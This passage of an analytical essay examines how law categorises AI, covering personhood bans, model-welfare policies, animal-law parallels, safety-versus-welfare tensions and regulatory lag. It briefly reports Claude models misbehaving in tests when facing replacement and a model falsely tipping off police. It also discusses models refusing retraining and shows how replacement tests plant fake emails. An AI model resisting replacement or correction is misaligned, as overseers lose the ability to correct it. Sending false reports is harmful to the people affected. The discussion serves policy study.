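The religious argument is harder to assess. Claggett bases his bill on *imago dei*, the doctrine that God made humans in his own image. People who believe this can consistently deny that AI has human dignity, but it doesn't follow that AI feels nothing, since many of them accept that dogs feel pain.

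In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) criticises Idaho and Utah for inconsistency. Their legislators told her or their colleagues that only humans should be persons, yet both states' laws keep personhood for corporations. She still agrees with denying legal personhood to today's AI, partly because an AI that had it might have no money to pay its victims.

### Could a state change its mind?

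In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no process for reviewing the science. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or required a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

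A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it likes, so Rost overstates the problem when he writes that the laws close the question permanently. But repeal takes time and political effort, and an AI can't vote or lobby for itself. An expiry date would make legislators reconsider a ban without anyone having to campaign for it. It would also carry little risk, because if a ban lapsed by accident, AI would still have no legal personhood, just as before the ban.

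Rost also worries that the exclusion bills could have a chilling effect on research. In 1996 Congress barred a federal health agency from using its money to promote gun control, and the agency's funding for gun research fell by 96%, even though the law did not ban such research. The comparison is suggestive but loose, as Rost partly concedes, because the exclusion bills don't address research budgets.

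Few people have opposed the bills on AI's behalf, and the main organised objections came from business. TechNet, a technology trade group, testified against Ohio's bill. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* reports that Missouri's Chamber of Commerce complained of unclear wording that could deter investment.

### Anthropic and Microsoft disagree

Some AI companies have their own policies on whether their products can suffer, and Anthropic has done the most. It announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025 and the next month included a welfare assessment in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. Researchers studied which tasks the model chose or avoided, and what it wrote when users treated it badly. It tended to avoid harmful tasks and produced text that resembled distress when users kept demanding them. Anthropic did not conclude that the model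 felt anything.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. It told them not to do so when a user might be at risk of self-harm, which puts human safety first where it could conflict with protecting the model. That November it promised to keep the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them.

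Anthropic now describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers reported that a model has internal representations of emotions that influence its behaviour. According to The Regulatory Review, they cautioned that the finding does not show whether the model feels anything.

These commitments are real, but they create no legal duties, so no regulator could fine Anthropic if it broke its promise and deleted an old model. Anthropic also assesses its own models, and it has commercial reasons to want both reassuring and intriguing results.

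Microsoft takes nearly the opposite approach. In an August 2025 essay, *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, Mustafa Suleyman predicted that companies would soon be able to build "seemingly conscious AI", which shows the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious, and argued that they should not build it. He mainly fears that people will believe in the illusion and campaign for AI rights, and he called work on model welfare premature and dangerous.

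Anthropic and Microsoft disagree mostly about which mistake would be worse. If Anthropic is wrong, people may waste effort on software that feels nothing and grow too attached to it. If Microsoft is wrong, companies may mistreat something that can suffer while training it not to show its suffering.

Suleyman fears a mass movement for AI rights, but the experiment by Chen and colleagues offered little support for this. Participants rated language models' emotional capacities very low even after watching a video about AI companions. However, they watched only one short video, and Suleyman is worried about people who talk to a convincing companion every day.

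Microsoft's approach makes it harder for researchers to tell whether a model has feelings. If a developer trains a model never to claim feelings, the model's denials are no longer evidence that it has none. Claims to have feelings are likewise not evidence of them when they come from a model that learned to talk like a person. Researchers would then have to rely more on studying what happens inside the model.

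### What animal law shows

Animal law has dealt for decades with beings that may suffer but can't explain how they feel. An animal's legal protection depends heavily on whether the law lists its species.

The main US law on laboratory animals, the Animal Welfare Act, requires research institutions to have a committee review experiments on covered animals. Scientists must consider alternatives to painful procedures, and institutions must report each year how many animals they used. But since 2002 the Act's definition of "animal" has excluded birds, rats (*Rattus*) and mice (*Mus*) bred for research. These rats and mice make up the great majority of mammals in American laboratories.

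Congress excluded common laboratory mice from the Animal Welfare Act, although science had not shown that they feel no pain. The Department of Agriculture had long left these mice out of its rules, but in 2000 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start including them. Congress wrote the exclusion into the statute after research groups objected to the cost and paperwork. Deer mice, which belong to another genus, still count as animals under the Act.

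The excluded mice still have some protection, because institutions that receive funding from the National Institutes of Health must follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates. A committee therefore reviews experiments on mice at a university with federal grants, but there may be no such review at a private company. If a state declared AI non-sentient, protection could similarly depend on who paid for the AI or which company made it.

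Britain took a different approach with the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The government's original bill covered only vertebrates, so it left out octopuses and crabs. The government then commissioned a review of more than 300 scientific studies, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The reviewers looked for signs such as an animal tending its wounds or accepting some injury to get something it values. They found strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and true crabs, and the government added the groups these animals belong to, cephalopods and decapod crustaceans, to the bill.

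The UK Act covers more kinds of animals than the US law, but its duties are much weaker. A committee can report on whether the government has properly considered how a policy affects animals' welfare, and a minister must respond to Parliament within three months. The Act does not itself stop a restaurant from boiling a crab alive.

The Act lists the groups it covers, although Rost presents the British committee as an alternative to legislating which species qualify. A minister can add other invertebrates by regulation, without a new act. The same kind of power would be useful in a law about AI, because a legislature could start with no AI systems on the list and still have a way to add one.

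However, evidence of feeling would be much harder to judge in AI than in a crab that guards a wound, because a language model has learned from millions of human descriptions of pain. Birch has warned that AI systems can reproduce the signs people look for without having the feelings. A British-style review of AI would need different tests from the ones that worked for crabs.

### When protecting AI makes it harder to control

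If legislators did classify some AI systems as moral patients, ordinary safety work could become legally risky. In their 2025 paper *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that developers confine AI systems, deceive them in tests, monitor them, alter them and shut them down. Doing these things to a person or an animal would raise serious ethical questions. They conclude that the tension between AI safety and AI welfare is moderately strong.

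Existing rules for animals and human research subjects suggest what regulation might look like:

| Safety measure | Possible wrong to the AI | What a protective law might require |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting a model down | Ending its existence | Keeping a copy of the weights |
| Testing it with a false scenario | Deception or distress | A committee's approval of the test plan |
| Retraining it | Changing its aims against its will | Written reasons and a copy of the earlier version |

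Testing would probably cause the most frequent conflicts. To find out whether a model would resist replacement, researchers may plant fake emails in which an engineer plans to replace it. They can't warn the model without spoiling the test. Ethics committees in psychology sometimes allow researchers to deceive volunteers when no honest method would work. They approve a whole study at once, so a committee for AI could approve one test design that researchers then ran 10,000 times.

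Retraining is a harder problem because a model's consent is a poor guide to whether it should be retrained. A model with dangerous aims may refuse to have them changed, and that refusal is a reason to retrain it. A legal right to veto retraining would best protect the most dangerous systems.

But being a moral patient does not normally give anyone such a veto. Courts can order a dangerous dog to be destroyed, even though cruelty to dogs is a crime. Governments can quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. A law on AI welfare could likewise let developers shut down a dangerous system immediately and justify it afterwards.

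Legislators would also have to decide what counts as one protected being. Inspectors can count individual animals, but one set of model weights can run thousands of conversations at once. If the law treated each conversation as a separate being, a popular chatbot service would end millions of them a day. The service could legally close every conversation if the law protected only the weights.

Some measures serve both aims. Saving the weights makes a shutdown reversible, so an overseer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous has less reason to hesitate. It is also cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up:

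10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

A model's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, although protecting the file from thieves costs more. Anthropic cited safety when it promised to keep old models' weights, because Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Promising to store a model instead of deleting it might make it resist replacement less, but only if it believes the promise.

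Better tools for reading a model's internal states could help with both safety and welfare, by revealing hidden plans and possible signs of suffering. Long has also argued that a model whose aims match its work would need less coercion. Critics may find this uncomfortable, since the same could be said of a servant bred to enjoy serving.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that the architecture of current AI makes it unlikely to be conscious, and that almost any rights for AI could lead to humans losing control. It recommends avoiding the conflict by keeping AI under human control and designing networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If this worked, developers could test and delete their models without worrying about harming them.

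Scientists don't agree on what makes a system conscious, so nobody can yet certify that an AI design rules out consciousness. A developer could still avoid features that several leading theories associate with consciousness, if doing so barely reduced performance. This would be more useful than a law declaring AI non-sentient, because it might change whether the AI can suffer.

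## Do categories change before or after capabilities do?

Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, when no AI system could have made much use of it. Shopping agents were spending people's money by early 2025, and standards bodies still have not finished a standard for identifying them. The personhood category looks early and the agent category late. Scholars have argued for decades about whether lawmakers can avoid acting either too early or too late.

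### Too early or too late

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution. Later the pollution was obvious, but too much else depended on cars to change them easily.

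Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, because their mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy replies that this also requires prediction, since flexibility costs money and someone who knows nothing about the likely harms can't tell how much of it to buy. He adds that people are rarely completely ignorant of a technology's effects. For example, the effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908.

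The law professor Gary Marchant says the *pacing problem*, the gap between fast technology and slow law, arises because many laws are written as if the world won't change, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating them. In 1958, for example, Congress banned food additives that caused cancer in animals. Scientists later found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress didn't exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

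Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, thinks the image of a race between law and technology is misleading. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, an article from 2003, she points out that most inventions leave the law with nothing to catch up on. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, adds that the metaphor treats law and technology as things whose progress one can measure. She describes four separate problems instead, and AI has produced examples of each:

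- People may want a special law for a new activity, such as shopping by AI agent.
- They may not know how an existing rule applies. The US rule on bank transfers doesn't say what happens when a program initiates one.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little. The US brake standard required a foot control even in a car that no human could drive.
- The reason for a rule may have disappeared. A New York law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, which makes little sense if the car steers itself.

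The New York example comes from *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026), a review of 62 legal works. Salvador separates regulatory lag, a process, from obsolescence, the condition of a particular rule. A rule is obsolete if changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to do more good than harm.

An old rule can work well while a newer one is already failing. The 1999 definition of "electronic agent" still fits a program like Operator. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations dates from 2023, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such thresholds may be losing their value. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

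A further objection, published by the Australian university UTS (2026), is that law influences what companies build. Google's car without pedals may be an example. After federal regulators told Google in 2016 that it would need exemptions or new rules, its car project, by then called Waymo, dropped the design and put its software into ordinary minivans. Waymo said it wanted to use mass-produced vehicles, so the rules may not have been the reason. But if law does shape a technology, it partly determines when a capability appears.

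### How long does the law take?

The *International AI Safety Report* contrasts AI systems that improve from month to month with major laws that take years. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 federal documents on AI and found that several of the enacted ones took over a year to pass. The slowest took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

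The 664-day example is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is a section of a flood-monitoring bill that covers research fellowships at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible research topic. The next longest example, at 445 days, set up AI training for government purchasing staff. These examples show that Congress is slow, but not that it was slow to respond to a new AI capability.

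*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how long governments took to respond to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Italy acted against ChatGPT after about 120 days, China had rules on generative AI in force after 258, President Biden signed an executive order after 334, and EU legislators agreed on the AI Act after 373. Italy was fastest because its regulator used existing data protection law.

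These numbers are for different stages of lawmaking. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, 976 days after ChatGPT's release. The choice of which event counts as the response can therefore affect the comparison more than how quickly each government acted.

In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert survey on European AI policy, 34% of respondents thought the AI Act's risk-based approach was likely to be future-proof, 24% thought it unlikely and 43% were neutral. One respondent rejected the idea that regulation always lags behind technology, arguing that the purpose of regulation is to set out values that new technologies must meet.

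### Dating ten categories

Dating individual categories gives a more direct test. For each of the ten categories in the table, the relevant dates are when someone wrote it, when an institution first applied it and when an AI system first met a stated capability threshold. A category is *ahead* if it was written more than a year before a system met the threshold, *behind* if it was written more than a year after, and *not comparable* if nobody can date the capability.

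The one-year margin is necessary because capability dates are imprecise. For example, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar interactive games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so AI passed 50% at some point in those eight months.

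| Category | Concerns | Written | First applied | Capability threshold, and when AI met it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Conscious automata" (library heading) | Minds | By February 1986 | Unknown | Is conscious: no accepted test | Not comparable |
| Electronic agents (US contract law) | Duties | July 1999 | 2000 | Places orders that nobody reviews: by the 1980s | Behind |
| Software as driver (US letter to Google) | Duties | February 2016 | February 2016 | Gives the public rides with no human driver: October 2020 | Ahead |
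| Electronic persons (European Parliament) | Persons | February 2017 | Never | Scores over 50% on ARC-AGI-3: 2026 | Ahead |
| Automatons as tools (library model) | Persons | August 2017 | 2020 | Writes a book without human-written templates: by March 2021 | Ahead |
| General-purpose models (EU AI Act) | Duties | November 2021 in draft, December 2023 in final form | August 2025 | Does many kinds of task from instructions alone: May 2020 | Behind |
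| No personhood for AI (Idaho) | Persons | Early 2022 | July 2022 | Scores over 50% on ARC-AGI-3: 2026 | Ahead |
| AI authorship guidance (US Copyright Office) | Duties | March 2023 | March 2023 | Writes a book without human-written templates: by March 2021 | Behind |
| Agent identity standards (NIST) | Duties | Unfinished in December 2026 | Not yet | Buys goods on live websites: by February 2025 | Behind |
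| AI prescribing (Utah) | Duties | January 2026 | January 2026 | Prescribes as safely as a doctor: not yet established | Not comparable |

Several of these results depend on which capability threshold is used. The translation programs that Riva and colleagues classified as tools in the library model had already existed for decades, so their rule precedes only programs that can write a book.

The threshold for electronic persons is also a compromise, because Parliament was thinking of robots that act independently in the physical world, and ARC-AGI-3 takes place on a screen. A stricter threshold would put the proposal even further ahead of the capability. Using Operator's release in January 2025 as the threshold would still put the proposal almost eight years ahead.

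Passing an exam is weak evidence that an AI system can treat patients safely, but it would give a clear date for when AI became capable of prescribing. Google's Med-PaLM reached the pass mark on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in December 2022, which would put Utah three years behind. Utah's pilots are partly meant to test whether AI can treat patients safely.

### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

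The AI Act is the standard example of a law that a new product overtook. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for models that could serve almost any purpose. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were negotiating the Act, and they added a chapter on such models. The usual account, which the LessWrong post repeats, is that ChatGPT forced the change.

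The EU's category of general-purpose AI is older than ChatGPT. In November 2021, a draft of the AI Act from the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, named general-purpose AI systems, mainly to exempt them. By May 2022, another draft proposed duties for their providers. Ministers approved a version with such duties on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, which was too soon for ChatGPT to have shaped the text.

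ChatGPT's popularity affected what the category contained. The Council's earlier version had extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for "foundation models", and the final deal that December created two tiers, with the stricter one for models above the computing threshold. If legislators had finished before ChatGPT, the Act might well have covered these models, but probably without a separate tier for the most powerful ones.

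The capability had appeared earlier still, by May 2020, when OpenAI published tests showing that one model, GPT-3, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic from a few written examples. The Commission's proposal followed eleven months later and did not mention such models. ChatGPT used a better model, but it also gave the public a free and simple way to try one. Legislators seem to have responded more to millions of people using the technology than to the research that made it possible.

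The LessWrong post's data fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Its author counted regulatory events worldwide from 2015 to 2025 and found that they rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards. Public searches for AI also rose, but statistical tests could not establish whether this attention led to regulation or whether both grew along with the technology.

A regulatory category can be out of date soon after it appears. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* describes rules that China's internet regulator released on 25 November 2022 for "deep synthesis" services, which generate synthetic media. The rules required providers to label synthetic content. ChatGPT came out five days later, and the following year China added rules for "generative AI", the term used elsewhere.

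### Do categories about minds come first?

In the ten cases, categories about minds or persons mostly came before the capabilities, and categories that assign duties mostly came after, as one might expect. Of the four categories about minds or persons, three came before and one is not comparable. Of the six that assign duties, four came after, one came before and one is not comparable.

This could easily be luck. Eight cases are comparable, and four of those are ahead. There are 70 ways to pick which four of eight cases are ahead, and in only five of them are all three categories about persons among the four. If timing had nothing to do with the type of category, the chance of this result would be:

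5 / 70 ≈ 0.07

Changing one threshold weakens the result considerably. The drafters of the 1999 act on electronic agents also had learning software in mind. If the threshold were an agent that plans its own purchases, as Operator did in 2025, the act would be 25 years ahead of the capability. Five cases would then be ahead, and the chance would rise to 10 in 56, or about 18%.

Even those figures are too generous, because they treat the cases as a random and independent sample. The ten are hand-picked, well documented and almost all American or European. Idaho's law shares a threshold with electronic persons, and the library model shares one with the copyright guidance. The thresholds were also set after the results were known, which makes it easy to choose ones that suit the theory. And a list of existing categories leaves out any that nobody has written yet, so it probably understates how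 often regulators are late.

A better study would draw categories at random from a large archive, such as the one Hung and colleagues used. One group of researchers would set the capability thresholds without knowing when the categories were written, and another would determine when each capability appeared.

The pattern still has a plausible explanation. A legislature can declare that AI is not a person without testing a system, hiring inspectors or deciding who must do what. Philosophers and science fiction writers raise the idea of AI personhood long before the technology exists. Bennett Moses notes that lawyers in the mid-twentieth century were already asking what would follow if the law treated a computer as a legal entity. A useful safety duty has to specify who must act and what they must do, and both are hard to determine before anyone has seen the product.

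The letter to Google suggests another explanation, which is that rules change first when existing law already restricts a product. The letter concerned duties, yet it came more than four years before Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public. Google had to ask early because federal standards already applied to every car it might sell. Utah likewise had to relax its rules before software could legally renew prescriptions there. Nobody needed permission to release GPT-3 or a shopping agent, so the rules came after those products.

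Whether a company needs approval before it sells something may therefore matter more than whether a category concerns minds or duties. This explanation fits all six duty categories, but it came from looking at the cases. A fair test would use new cases, such as AI in aviation, where companies need approval, and AI in office software, where they usually don't.

### Accidents, lawsuits and a river

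Categories can also change for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. *Category drift* is a change over time in what a category covers or how people apply it, whether or not its wording changes.

Accidents are one possible cause. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of laws on misinformation since 1995, finds that lawmaking increased around the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and around the release of ChatGPT. New technology was therefore only one of several triggers.

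Accidents seem to change what companies do faster than they change categories. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that Uber suspended testing within nine days, while the US road safety agency's crash-reporting order came three years later. The same paper compared risk levels in the six months before and after notable events in automated driving, and found no statistically significant change after any of them. If a company quickly pauses testing after an accident, that could hide the accident's effect on risk levels.

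Courts mostly extend old categories to AI instead of creating new ones. *Visible to the Court* (2026) finds that the number of US federal court opinions involving AI has more than doubled since 2023, and that judges have mainly applied existing legal doctrines. The ruling that Character.AI's app was a product for some claims is one example of drift. The judge was ruling on an app that a boy had used more than a year earlier, so her decision was not a response to a new capability.

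Some of the earliest bills came from political disputes about something other than AI. Idaho's was mainly about animals and nature, and Washington State's had a similar origin. In November 2024, voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, according to The Regulatory Review. Three months later, state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for eleven kinds of nonhuman entities, including AI. He called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda".

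Comparing states helps separate the effects of politics from those of AI capability. ChatGPT became available across the United States on the same day, but only four states have barred AI from personhood, so differences in capability can't explain why Idaho has such a law and Oregon doesn't. Capability may still explain some of the national trend. According to AI Frontiers, legislators have introduced these bills at an accelerating rate since 2025, and the newer ones focus directly on AI.

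Idaho's law is therefore ahead of capabilities only by accident, not because its sponsors foresaw advanced AI agents.

### Making categories easier to correct

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) would prefer lawmakers to write fewer special categories for technology. He argues that fear of new inventions leads to brittle rules that protect established companies and displace older legal principles. Italy's quick use of data protection law partly supports him. But *Visible to the Court* finds that relying on existing law has left some AI incidents unresolved, so courts can't fill every gap.

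If lawmakers do write a new category, they can let a regulator update part of it. The AI Act lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticizes this power for covering only the Act's annexes and not the definition of an AI system. The Commission can also change the computing threshold, which is in the main text, so the criticism is slightly too harsh. But the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight areas already listed, so it could add a new kind of hiring tool but not a tool for grocery shopping.

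These limits are useful because a company needs to know which rules will apply when its product is ready, and because elected legislators should decide what a law is about. It makes sense for them to delegate a number that engineers can make obsolete, such as 10^25, and to keep control of the basic definition.

Scheduled reviews make regulators reconsider categories. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the high-risk list and the banned practices, and must review other parts of the Act every four years. If the need for a change arises at a random time, the average wait is six months for an annual review and two years for a four-yearly one. Any new legislation would take longer still.

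A review also achieves little if change is politically difficult. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarises a study in which Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein call the EU's rules a "rigidity trap". Trein says that adjusting the rules in response to evidence has proved harder than repealing parts of them. The researchers prefer the American approach, in which states regulate particular dangers as they appear and can copy what works. That gives legislators more to learn from, but it usually means they act only after someone has been hurt. American law can be rigid too, as the outdated federal definition of AI shows.

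Sunset clauses, the expiry dates that Tony Rost proposed for exclusion laws, put more pressure on legislators to act, but they are riskier for safety duties than for those laws. If a duty to report crashes expired during a political deadlock, companies could stop reporting, and those that disliked the duty would have a reason to prolong the deadlock. Congress repeatedly renewed some Patriot Act surveillance powers, then let three lapse in March 2020 when it could not agree on changes. A safety duty should therefore have a review date but stay in force until legislators replace it.

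Part of the delay occurs before any legislator is involved. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, proposes measuring how long incidents take to reach regulators separately from how long institutions take to respond. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Better logging might have shortened that time, but no review schedule could have.

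The same paper recommends revisable thresholds that trigger action. For AI agents, a law could require a review whenever a system passes 50% on a named test. With ARC-AGI-3 as the test, a review would have been triggered by November 2026, whereas a four-year cycle starting at the test's launch would have delayed it until March 2030. The law would have to specify how to run the test, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. It would also have to provide for replacing the test, since a benchmark that models have nearly solved can't be used to detect the next advance.
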